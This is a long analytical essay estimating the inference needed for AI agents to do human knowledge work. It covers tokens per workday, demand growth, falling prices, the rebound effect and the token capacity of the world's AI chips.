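Agents have made the conversion harder because they read far more than they write. In 2026 an engineer modelling AI's electricity demand assumed that a workday of AI labour took about 140 million tokens, with a range of about 40 million to 1.3 billion. A critic replied with records from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose staff use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to build financial models, draw charts and analyse company earnings. Eight hours of this work cost the firm roughly $7 to $30 in tokens. At about $1 per million tokens of all types, that is 7 to 30 million tokens.

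The engineer accepted most of the criticism and suggested 5 million tokens. The critic thought this was too low and proposed 15 million, and the engineer's revised model uses about 12 million. Its range still extends to about 100 million, because the firm's tasks may be unusually easy to automate, and work that depends on judgement or on knowing a company well could take many more tokens.

All these figures count both the tokens read and the tokens written, so we can't compare them directly with Epoch's 0.8 to 8 million output tokens. SemiAnalysis reports that its agents read about 300 tokens for each one they write. If the same ratio holds for the analysts' tasks, their total of 7 to 30 million tokens includes only about 23,000 to 100,000 output tokens. So the critic's figure looks several times larger than Epoch's but implies much less output.

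Another firm's coding agents read even more tokens for each one they wrote. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* reports that a call centre consultancy's agents made 2.03 million requests to Claude in 27 days. The agents read 388.5 billion tokens, of which 374.2 billion were cached, and wrote 393 million. On average, they read about 191,000 tokens and wrote 194 per request.

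The consultancy accepted 5,610 changes to its software over the same period, so each accepted change took an average of about 69 million input tokens and 70,000 output tokens. The records do not include how long a programmer would have needed to make the changes. If each change would have taken a programmer one hour, a workday's worth of changes would take 560,000 output tokens. If each would have taken half a day, it would take 140,000. Both figures are below Epoch's range.

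Output per workday may be lower in these records because the models are newer and may solve the same problem with less reasoning, and because firms choose jobs that suit the model, while METR chooses tasks to test its limits. Two firms are very little evidence, and SemiAnalysis itself estimated how long its analysts would have taken. Still, 0.8 to 8 million output tokens is probably too high for the routine work that agents do well in late 2026. It may be about right, or too low, for the harder work they would have to take on before offices changed broadly.

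Confusing total tokens with output tokens can produce absurd results. Harness, an agent application from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, had 1.54 million daily users in early November and used about 92 trillion tokens a day, or 60 million per user (The Business Times' *DeepSeek’s AI agent platform hits 1.54 million daily users*). At 240,000 tokens per worker, each user would have the equivalent of 250 digital workers. But most of the 60 million tokens are probably cached input. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that cached prompts made up more than 85 per cent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. If Harness agents read between 300 and 1,000 tokens for each one they write, the average user gets 60,000 to 200,000 output tokens a day. That is less than one worker-equivalent by any of the token-based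 rates Epoch used.

But counting only output understates the load on the chips. At list prices for the Claude model it used, the consultancy's tokens would have cost about $140,000, of which $75,000 was for cached input, $57,000 for new input and only $8,000 for output. When the firm tried a smaller DeepSeek model on a rented server with four Nvidia H200 chips, the server spent most of its time reprocessing earlier text and wrote at most 213 tokens a second. This is why Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models reading time and writing time separately in its estimate of world capacity.

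The amount an agent reads also depends on how people divide the work. In the earlier example, an agent that added 1,000 tokens to its record at each step read 1.2 million tokens over a 50-step job. Eight separate jobs of that length would take about 10 million tokens of reading, while one 400-step job would take about 80 million, although the agent writes the same amount in both cases. Developers can reduce the reading by having the agent summarise its record as it goes, but the summary may omit a detail the agent needs later. Multiplying the tokens for a one-hour task by eight, as Epoch did, therefore gives at best a rough figure for a day-long task.

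### Counting agents instead of tokens

An alternative is to count how many agents could run at once and compare their hours with people's. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarise an Epoch AI estimate of this kind. It starts from the shipments of high-bandwidth memory projected for 2025 to 2027. Shortages of this fast memory, which is fitted next to an AI chip's processor, limit how many chips manufacturers can make. Epoch AI calculated how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the industry could produce with those shipments, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run.

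The result is 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models, according to Epoch AI. If each agent ran nonstop, it would work 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week. Together, the agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

Much of the range comes from the choice of model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much cheaper model. By the same conversion, the DeepSeek agents would work as many hours as 8 billion employees, about the world's population.

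These numbers show what the hardware could support if it only ran agents. Companies also use chips for training and research, and some chips may sit unused until a data centre can house them. In a separate calculation of revenue, Li and Bye assume that only 20 per cent of the computing serves paying customers, which they regard as a cautious figure. Applying that share to the number of agents leaves about 7 to 34 million, which would work as many hours as 28 to 144 million employees.

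An hour of an agent's time is also a poor measure of work. An agent that writes 30 tokens a second without a break produces about 2.6 million output tokens a day. If one person's workday takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, the agent does the work of between a third of a worker and three workers. Counting hours gives three workers, because the agent runs for three eight-hour shifts a day, and this is close to the top of the token-based range. If a workday takes as few tokens as SemiAnalysis's records suggest, counting hours greatly underestimates the agent's work.

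Epoch's two estimates do not show how much AI labour grew in a year, because they differ in scope and method. The estimate of 7 million is based on tokens and covers one company's inference chips in 2025, while the estimate of 140 to 720 million is based on hours and covers three years of shipments to the whole industry.

### Replacing 1, 10 and 50 per cent of knowledge work

We can now estimate the inference needed for a given share of office work. Assume that the world has a billion knowledge workers, a round number for people who work mainly with information. Then

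output tokens per second = share of work × 1 billion × output tokens per workday ÷ 86,400

Dividing by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives the average tokens per second over 24 hours. For 10 per cent of the work at 0.8 million tokens per workday, the average is 100 million × 800,000 ÷ 86,400, or about 0.9 billion tokens a second. The table shows the results for three shares of the work and three rates of tokens per workday.

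| Output tokens per workday | 1% of the work | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000–100,000 (inferred from analysts' tasks) | 0.003–0.01 billion a second | 0.03–0.1 billion | 0.1–0.6 billion |
| 240,000 (speed of thought) | 0.03 billion | 0.3 billion | 1.4 billion |
| 0.8–8 million (METR's tasks) | 0.09–0.9 billion | 0.9–9 billion | 5–46 billion |

The bottom row is the safest guide for planning because it comes from records of software tasks that were hard for the model. Routine work may need only a tenth as much inference or less. Automating 50 per cent of the work would probably require more than 50 times as much inference as automating 1 per cent, since firms would automate the easiest tasks first and later tasks would each take more tokens, as the GATE model also assumes.

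Epoch's figure for OpenAI in 2025 is 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 0.22 billion a second. By the bottom row, that is enough for between 0.2 and 2.4 per cent of the world's knowledge work. Yet most executives reported no effect on productivity or employment at the time. People used many of those tokens for conversation, private questions and help with work they still did themselves. A supplier can therefore produce enough tokens for millions of worker-equivalents while replacing far fewer workers.

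The 24-hour average understates peak demand. If all the work had to happen in the same eight hours, the chips would have to produce tokens three times as fast. Time zones spread the load, and agents can work overnight on tasks that nobody needs until morning, but an employee who is waiting for an answer wants it immediately.

The table also leaves out the tokens that agents read. If 10 per cent of knowledge work took 7 to 30 million tokens of all types per workday, agents would process 8 to 35 billion tokens a second, of which only about 0.03 to 0.1 billion would be output. Comparing the larger range with the chips' output capacity would make the world seem far short of capacity, even if it had plenty.

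### Why a worker-equivalent is not a worker

These conversions apply only to tasks that AI can do, because more tokens do not help with a task that a model cannot do at all. Epoch found that no current model met its standard for employees. This does not change how many worker-equivalents a data centre can supply, but it greatly reduces how many jobs they could fill.

Failed attempts also use tokens. If each attempt takes 2 million output tokens and half succeed, a usable result takes 4 million on average, not counting the work of checking it. This assumes that earlier failures don't change the chance that the next attempt succeeds. GPT-5 failed some METR tasks every time, and repeated attempts at those would have used tokens without producing a usable result.

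The number of workers also leaves out how fast they work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of an AI at 50 times the speed of human thought. Those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million copies running at human speed. The faster copies would be better at a project in which each step depends on the last, because they could in principle finish a year's thinking in about a week. The two groups would be about equally useful for answering a million unrelated customers.

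More agents can't always make up for a lack of ability. The experiments reviewed in Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* suggest that running many agents in parallel mainly gets through more problems in a given time, and does much less to help them solve harder ones. The conversion counts a million agents as a million worker-equivalents regardless of the task. They could process a million insurance claims at once, but on one difficult design they might do little better than a hundred agents.

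It also gives every token the same value. A fleet of DeepSeek agents would be at least 30 times larger than a fleet running Claude Fable 5 on the same chips, but the larger fleet is an advantage only where the cheaper model does the job well enough. SemiAnalysis's staff use agents partly for analyses they could not have done before. Nobody would have been employed to do that work, so counting it as hours of replaced labour overstates the effect on jobs, though it may still be worth more to the firm than the routine charts its junior analysts used to draw.

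## How demand for inference grows with adoption

A company can need ten times as much inference as it did last year even if few more of its staff use AI. Its daily demand is

tokens per day = users × tasks handed over per user × tokens per task

In the hypothetical company below, the number of users rises by 30 per cent, each user hands over twice as many tasks, and the average task takes four times as many tokens.

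| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1.3× |
| Tasks per user per day | 5 | 10 | 2× |
| Tokens of all types per task | 20,000 | 80,000 | 4× |
| Tokens of all types per day | 100 million | 1.04 billion | 10.4× |

Doubling the number of steps in an agent's task is enough to raise tokens per task fourfold. Even with no new users, the company's demand would have risen eightfold.

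### Growth after adoption levels off

A firm can't have more users than staff, but tasks per user and tokens per task have no fixed ceiling. Someone using a chatbot has to read each answer before asking the next question, but someone using agents can start several jobs and leave them running overnight. Their use is then limited by how much work they can describe and check, and by how much their employer will pay.

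OpenAI's staff are an extreme case. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. Between November 2025 and June 2026, monthly output tokens rose more than fiftyfold for the median OpenAI researcher and thirteenfold for the median employee in a legal role. These figures cover only people who were already using AI, so they measure how heavily people use it, not how many use it. On a typical day, agents ran for a combined 71 hours for employees at the 99th percentile, or about three at a time around the clock, compared with 2.5 hours for the median employee.

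OpenAI doesn't limit how much its staff use AI, and people outside the company use it far less. About two thirds of Codex users on business accounts never ran two agents at once during the week studied. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers each month by output tokens per active user. By this measure, use at typical firms grew by a factor of only 1.9 to 2.8 in a year, depending on the industry. In June, the top tenth of firms produced 8.3 times as many tokens per user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January, but many of the firms in the top tenth in June may not have been in it in January.

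Demand could rise a lot without new users if typical firms follow the heavy users. Johnston and colleagues found that 17.3 per cent of users on business accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks, and that Codex produced 63.3 per cent of all output tokens on these accounts. The average Codex user therefore got about ten times as many output tokens from Codex as the average user got from ChatGPT. If everyone else took up Codex and used it as heavily, total output would be about four times as large. The increase would probably be smaller, because early adopters tend to be the people with the most use for a tool.

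People are also giving AI longer tasks. In December 2025, 2.1 per cent of Codex users on personal accounts gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share had risen to 25.6 per cent. An automated classifier estimated these times from a small sample of requests, and the figures don't measure whether Codex completed the tasks.

When a product is young, new users can still add more to demand than increased use per user. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Codex's weekly users had more than tripled after the release of a new model, while its weekly tokens had grown fivefold. Tokens per user had therefore risen by no more than about two thirds.

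Businesses that adopt AI can go on to spend much more on it. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that among 85,000 businesses that use the payments company Ramp, the share paying for Anthropic's services has barely grown since July, and the share paying for OpenAI's has been flat since mid-2025. But businesses that were already Anthropic customers in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much with it a year later. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports a similar figure from the company's filing for its stock market listing. For every $100 a group of customers had spent, the group later spent about $900, after allowing for those who left. Both figures are based on total spending, so a few very large customers could account for much of the growth.

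Some customers have begun to resist high AI bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes an AI consultant whose client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. It also quotes the head of the company Mill warning that businesses may switch to cheaper models. Switching would reduce their spending but not necessarily the number of tokens they use.

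### Token totals

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed by Google, and by all suppliers together, had been growing about tenfold a year. Google's growth has probably slowed. In October 2025, Google (2025) reported processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, over 20 times as many as a year earlier. The rate Epoch AI quoted for Google in May, 1.2 billion tokens a second, is about 3.2 quadrillion a month. That is about 2.4 times the October figure after seven months, or growth of about 4.5 times a year.

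The newest figures suggest a similar pace. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that other companies' software sent nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's models in the third quarter of 2026, a 4.6-fold rise from 7 billion a year earlier. The number of Gemini app users grew by only 54 per cent over the same period, but the app is a separate product, so these figures can't be used to calculate tokens per user.

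| Measure | Period | Growth at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | October 2024 to October 2025 | More than 20× |
| Google, all products | October 2025 to May 2026 | About 4.5× |
| Google, other companies' software | Third quarter 2025 to third quarter 2026 | 4.6× |
| All suppliers worldwide | Year to spring 2026 | About 10× |
| Output tokens per user at OpenAI's typical business customers | Year to mid-2026 | 1.9× to 2.8× |

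Demand that grows tenfold a year is 1,000 times as large after three years, compared with about 90 times if it grows 4.5-fold a year, so a forecast depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Tenfold a year now looks too fast as a default assumption, at least for Google.

Exponential View, a research publication cited by Epoch AI, estimates the worldwide total at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Hale (2026), in *'Today, the token economy is emerging'*, reports that China alone uses more than 140 trillion a day, or 1.6 billion a second, which is about a third of that estimate. Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, in *The next phase of enterprise AI*, puts OpenAI's traffic from other companies' software at more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or 0.25 billion a second, not counting ChatGPT.

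These totals probably combine input and output tokens from both small and large models. They can also grow without people delegating more work to AI. For example, Google produces many tokens for the summaries it places above search results, whether or not the person searching wanted one.

Figures for single companies have similar faults. Epoch AI cites reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, about 24 million per person per day. Epoch assumed 25 input tokens for each output token, which gives around 1 million output tokens per person per day. But the agents in the company records described earlier used 300 to 1,000 input tokens for each output token. At those ratios, each Meta employee would have received about 20,000 to 80,000 output tokens a day.

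Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch calculates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, a cheaper Chinese model, after accounting for the cost of input tokens. Actual use may be much lower than this limit.

Epoch then estimated how much inference the world's software engineers would need if they used AI at the Meta and Apple rates. It assumed that 47 per cent of about 30 million engineers use AI daily, and calculated that they would need between 0.2 billion and 4 billion output tokens a second. The lower figure depends on the ratio of 25 to 1, and would fall to about a tenth or less at the ratios seen in agents' records.

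### Agents and people

The routing service OpenRouter estimates that agents and people each accounted for about half a trillion tokens in its running count in February 2026. By August, Tom's Hardware reported, the estimates had risen to 7.3 trillion for agents and 1.4 trillion for people.

Cached input made up more than 85 per cent of the tokens agents used. Without it, agents used at most about 1.1 trillion tokens, which is less than the human total, although some of the human tokens may be cached too. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenRouter, found that cached tokens accounted for nearly all of the relative growth in token use, so much of the increase came from agents rereading their own records.

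The division between agents and people is also approximate. OpenRouter labels each customer's access key as human, agentic or mixed, using signals such as how often it is used to call tools and the time between requests. Mixed traffic grew 4.7-fold over the same six months, and the agents' lead could be larger or smaller depending on how much of that traffic comes from agents. Most AI users use a chatbot directly from its maker, so OpenRouter's customers are not typical.

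### The falling price of fixed performance

Falling prices are one reason people can afford so many more tokens. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises research at Epoch AI on how fast prices have fallen. Roodman and Bye took five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each date in the past three years, they found the lowest cost of reaching a given score with any model then available. That cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

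The method accounts for models that charge less per token but use more tokens. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which used prices per token, produced rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

In one example, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 scored 75 per cent on a hard science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop. If the price had fallen 13-fold a year, it would have dropped only about 47-fold in 18 months.

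The example is so extreme partly because prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. At first they drop by 66 per cent a quarter, so work that costs $100 would cost little more than $1 a year later. Two years after a model first reaches that level, the decline has slowed to 32 per cent a quarter, so work that costs $100 then would still cost about $21 a year later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to offer a new ability can briefly charge extra for it, until competitors catch up.

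By their comparison, the price of AI has fallen 4 times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 54 times as fast as that of electricity. If these multiples are ratios of exponential rates of decline, they imply the yearly falls in the table.

| Technology | AI's price fell faster by | Implied fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI, at a fixed benchmark score | – | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 4 times | 47% |
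| Computing | 6 times | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 18 times | 13% |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 54 times | 5% |

Two AI models with the same benchmark score may not be equally useful, whereas a unit of electricity could do exactly the same work in 1973 as it could decades before. Roodman and Bye accept that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. Small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be less dependable elsewhere, so the price of dependable work has probably fallen more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score. The total cost of a finished task, including human checking, has fallen more slowly still.

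METR (2026) points out that measures of this kind also give prices only for scores that some model can reach. An index of falling prices therefore misses the new demand that can arise when a model first becomes able to do a task.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that prices fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It attributes roughly a threefold yearly gain to better methods, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. The estimates are very uncertain, especially for software engineering, where the paper had only 13 usable data points and the results were consistent with no price decline at all. This is a serious gap because people use agents for programming more than for anything else.

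### The rising cost of the best models

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In their example, inference becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly better score requires 100 times as much inference. The cost of the best result then rises tenfold, even though every earlier result has become cheaper.

That estimate is based on only a handful of record-setting models for each test, and newer models do not always cost more to use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 costs about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 costs about 25 per cent less for typical work than Fable 5. These are Anthropic's own figures for work its customers already do, so the cost of attempting the hardest problems could still have risen.

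Toby Ord and Epoch AI have debated how long these high costs will last. Ord argues that the newer form of training, in which a model learns by trial and error, helps mostly by teaching models to use longer reasoning well, so each better result needs more inference every time someone wants it. Ord estimates from an OpenAI chart that this training needs about 10,000 times as much computing to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

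Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes that the cost persists. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of the problems on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Epoch also considers the 10,000-fold figure weak, because OpenAI's chart has no numbers on its computing axis and better training methods can more than double the gain from extra computing.

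Epoch imagines a task that only one model can do, at a cost of $50,000. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the task costs $500 after two years. If it falls fivefold a year, the lower end of Epoch's range, reaching $500 takes almost three years. Roodman and Bye later found that prices fall fastest at first, which supports Epoch's view. But Epoch adds that models below some minimum size may not work well as agents, which would eventually slow the decline.

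Both positions can be right, because Ord's is about the newest abilities and Epoch's is about any one ability as it ages. As a result, many people will probably be able to afford an ability one to three years after a model first shows it at great expense. Total demand depends on whether users are content with last year's abilities. Anthropic's customers mostly are not, since models released in the six months to the end of September accounted for over 80 per cent of the company's third-quarter revenue, according to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

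### The rebound effect

The Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power would find so many new uses. Economists call this a rebound effect. For AI,

growth in spending = growth in use ÷ fall in price

If the price halves and use triples, spending rises by 50 per cent. If the price halves and use rises by only 50 per cent, spending falls by a quarter. Economists describe the response with the price elasticity of demand, which can be calculated here as

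elasticity = log(growth in use) ÷ log(fall in price)

Spending rises when prices fall if the elasticity is above 1. It is 1.6 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

Spending on AI has risen steeply. Understanding AI cites an Exponential View estimate that AI revenue reached a yearly rate of $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times as much as a year earlier. But if use grows tenfold a year and the price falls 13-fold, which are the best-known figures, these formulas give an elasticity of 0.9 and a 23 per cent fall in spending.

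The calculation fails because the two figures describe different goods. The 13-fold fall is in the price of reaching a fixed score, while the tenfold rise covers tokens of every kind, many of them used for work that no model could do a year earlier. In the invented example below, customers want 100 routine jobs done each year, whatever the price. In the second year, a new model can also do difficult jobs.

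| | Jobs | Tokens per job | Price per job | Total tokens | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, routine jobs | 100 | 100,000 | $1.00 | 10 million | $100 |
| Year 2, routine jobs | 100 | 10,000 | $0.077 | 1 million | $8 |
| Year 2, difficult jobs | 33 | 3 million | $12.50 | 99 million | $412 |
| Year 2, all jobs | 133 | – | – | 100 million | $420 |

In this example, the price of a routine job falls 13-fold, total tokens rise tenfold and spending rises 4.2-fold, roughly as in the real figures. The formula gives an elasticity of 0.9, but the true elasticity for routine jobs is zero, because customers buy no more of them at the lower price and all the growth comes from a new ability.

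Dividing spending by tokens gives a more consistent comparison. If spending rose 4.2-fold while tokens rose tenfold, the average price per token fell only about 2.4-fold. The spending and token figures do not cover exactly the same period, and the average also depends on the mix of models and on how many tokens are cached. Even so, this estimate is closer to what customers experienced than the 13-fold figure.

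Total spending on AI has risen while the price of fixed performance has fallen. This is consistent with a strong rebound effect, in which lower prices increase use so much that total spending rises, but better models could have caused the rise by themselves. Measuring the rebound would require a case in which the price changed and the model did not. If better models are the main cause, demand will depend on further progress, and price cuts alone may not sustain it.

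Spending can also grow much faster than the computing it buys. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold. Part of the difference is profit, since Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar after paying to serve customers, up from 12 cents. The company's recent price cuts therefore probably don't depend on investors covering the cost of each request. Anthropic also reported that customers wanted more than its available computing could deliver, so its sales understate demand at those prices.

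## How much inference the world's chips can supply

Anthropic couldn't meet its customers' demand for inference in 2026, but that doesn't mean there was a worldwide shortage. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the Blackwell chips (Nvidia's newest generation) sold by the end of 2025 could together generate between 0.5 and 20 billion tokens a second. The rate depends mostly on how much text the model has to process before it responds.

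### Reading, writing and batching

A chip handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for each token so it doesn't have to repeat the work. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time.

During prefill, the chip fetches the model's parameters from memory and uses them on thousands of tokens together, so the speed of its arithmetic limits how fast it can work. During decode, it has to fetch the parameters again for every new token, along with the stored results for that user's text, and it does little arithmetic with them. The limit is memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver each second.

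In an example worked through by Epoch AI, a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips runs Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes a second, so fetching them all takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Doing this to write one token for one user would be very wasteful, so operators group users into a batch and use each fetch to write a token for every user in it.

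Suppose B users each send a prompt of 8,000 tokens and want an answer of 1,000. Then

arithmetic time = 1.5 × B milliseconds

memory time = 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

Almost all of the 869 milliseconds goes to fetching the parameters a thousand times, and each fetch serves the whole batch. With chunked prefill, the rack can process the next batch's prompts while it generates the current answers, so the total time is roughly the longer of the two steps.

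| Users at once | Arithmetic time | Memory time | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 s | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 0.60 s | 1.07 s | 374,000 | 935 |
| 870 | 1.31 s | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | 1.87 s | 667,000 | 333 |

Up to about 870 users, each extra user slows the rack very little. Beyond that, the rack is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic, so a larger batch only makes everyone wait longer.

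Operators can also have a small, fast model guess the next few tokens and have the large model check them all in one pass. This roughly triples the speed of writing when memory is the limit but doesn't speed up reading, so overall output rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2. With this and some details the simple formulas omit, the theoretical output is a little over 600,000 tokens a second.

Real racks produce fewer tokens than Epoch AI's theory predicts. Epoch compared the theory with 111 test runs of a nearly identical model and found that chips reached about 65 per cent of their stated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their stated bandwidth, with a delay of 5 milliseconds at each step. Correcting for these reduces the rack's estimated output to about 400,000 tokens a second. This figure is an extrapolation, because the largest tests used far fewer chips than a full rack.

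### From one rack to the world's chips

By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks. If each rack generated 400,000 tokens a second, together they would generate about 19 billion. The full calculation, which models the faster GB300 separately, gives 20 billion. The last column of the next table multiplies the output by the number of tokens read for each token generated.

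| Prompt and answer | Output tokens per second | Input tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 160 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 150 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion | 64 billion |

When prompts grow from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens, the chips process about as many prompt tokens as before but produce fewer answers. At 128,000 tokens, they also process fewer prompt tokens, because each token of a long prompt takes more computing.

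The lowest figure is probably too low for agents, because it treats every prompt as new text. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, report that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic on AI servers, and that more than 95 per cent of prompt tokens in their data come from the cache. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a hardware test that replays recorded coding sessions, the chips also process only the new text at each turn. Nvidia puts the average request in that test at about 27,000 tokens and the range at 5,000 to 131,000, so the middle row may be the best guide to ordinary agent work.

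Even with caching, a long context slows output, because the chip has to fetch the stored results for every token it writes. For Kimi K2.6, these results take up about 280 megabytes at 8,000 tokens of context and about 4.5 gigabytes at 128,000. At 30 per cent of its stated bandwidth, a rack could fetch the 4.5 gigabytes about 38,000 times a second. All 48,000 racks could then produce nearly 2 billion output tokens a second, four times the figure in the table. This rough estimate leaves out the arithmetic needed for new text, which would lower it, and the guessing technique, which would raise it.

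The Blackwell racks had about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so the world total could be up to 2.5 times as large. But companies also need chips for training and research. OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and other work, according to Epoch AI, and WEKA's *New Research Challenges GPU Utilization as Measure of Inference Infrastructure* (2026) cites an estimate that inference accounts for 34 per cent of spending on AI infrastructure. Multiplying 2.5 by an inference share of 34 to 50 per cent gives 0.85 to 1.25, so the Blackwell figures also serve as a rough estimate of the world's inference capacity. They are probably too high for language models, because older chips are worse at running them and many chips do other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

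### Why the growth rates differ

Epoch AI expects the world's inference capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and prompt length. This matches the growth in the arithmetic speed of the world's chips. Their memory bandwidth has grown faster, at 4.1-fold a year, but the slower of the two sets the limit in the long run.

A newer index, introduced in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), shows faster growth. It accounts for memory and the connections between chips, and estimates how many agents a chip could serve at once if each had 262,000 tokens in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. By this index, the capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*), while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

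| Measure | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computing power, all chips | Since 2022 | 3.3× |
| Raw computing power, all chips | Year to mid-2026 | 2.6× |
| Raw computing power, new chips each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Output of a fixed model | Forecast from end of 2025 | 3.4× |
| Agents served at once, all chips | Year to mid-2026 | 4.6× |

Part of the difference comes from the periods covered. Epoch AI's 3.3-fold average includes the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT's release. Sales of new computing power were growing about sixfold a year in 2023 but have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

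The rest comes from what each measure counts. Blackwell chips improved on the previous generation, Hopper, much more in memory and connections than in arithmetic. The Russian trade article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that one GB300 can serve eight times as many agents as an H200, the best Hopper chip. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied about 73 per cent of the world's capacity for agents but half of its raw computing power. A forecast of 3.4-fold growth may therefore be too high for short requests, where arithmetic is the limit. It was too low for long agent sessions in the past year.

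Growth for agents will probably slow too. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. If additions keep growing 3.3-fold a year, growth in the total will eventually fall to that rate. The jump from Hopper to Blackwell was also unusually large, and Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, should serve only about 2.2 times as many agents per chip as the GB300. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no sales of Vera Rubin by the end of July.

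The index measures what chips could do with ideal software. In a check on a newer model, Kimi K3, the GB300's performance was about half of what the index predicted. If older chips fall short by a similar proportion, the index's growth rate is still right, though its level is too high.

### Enough for half of office work?

Doing half of the world's knowledge work would take 5 to 46 billion output tokens a second, at the rates from METR's software tasks. The next table shows when capacity would reach each end of that range if it grew 3.4-fold a year from the end of 2025. The third row uses the rough estimate for cached prompts.

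| Prompt length | End of 2025 | Late 2026 | Reaches 5 billion | Reaches 46 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 61 billion | Before 2026 | After 0.7 years (autumn 2026) |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 18 billion | Before 2026 | After 1.7 years (autumn 2027) |
| 128,000, mostly cached | 2 billion | 6 billion | After 0.7 years (autumn 2026) | After 2.6 years (mid-2028) |
| 128,000, all new | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | After 1.9 years (late 2027) | After 3.7 years (autumn 2029) |

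At the lower rates estimated for routine work, the requirement is only 0.1 to 0.6 billion, and the Blackwell chips of 2025 could have supplied most or all of that even in the worst case.

The main weakness of this comparison is that it uses Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI rates about level with GPT-5, a model from August 2025. Even today's much stronger models can't do half of office work, and a model that could might be larger. If it needed ten times as much computing per token, every date in the table would be 1.9 years later. Allowing for peak demand at three times the average would add another 0.9 years. With both corrections and the longest uncached prompts, capacity wouldn't reach the upper figure until 2032.

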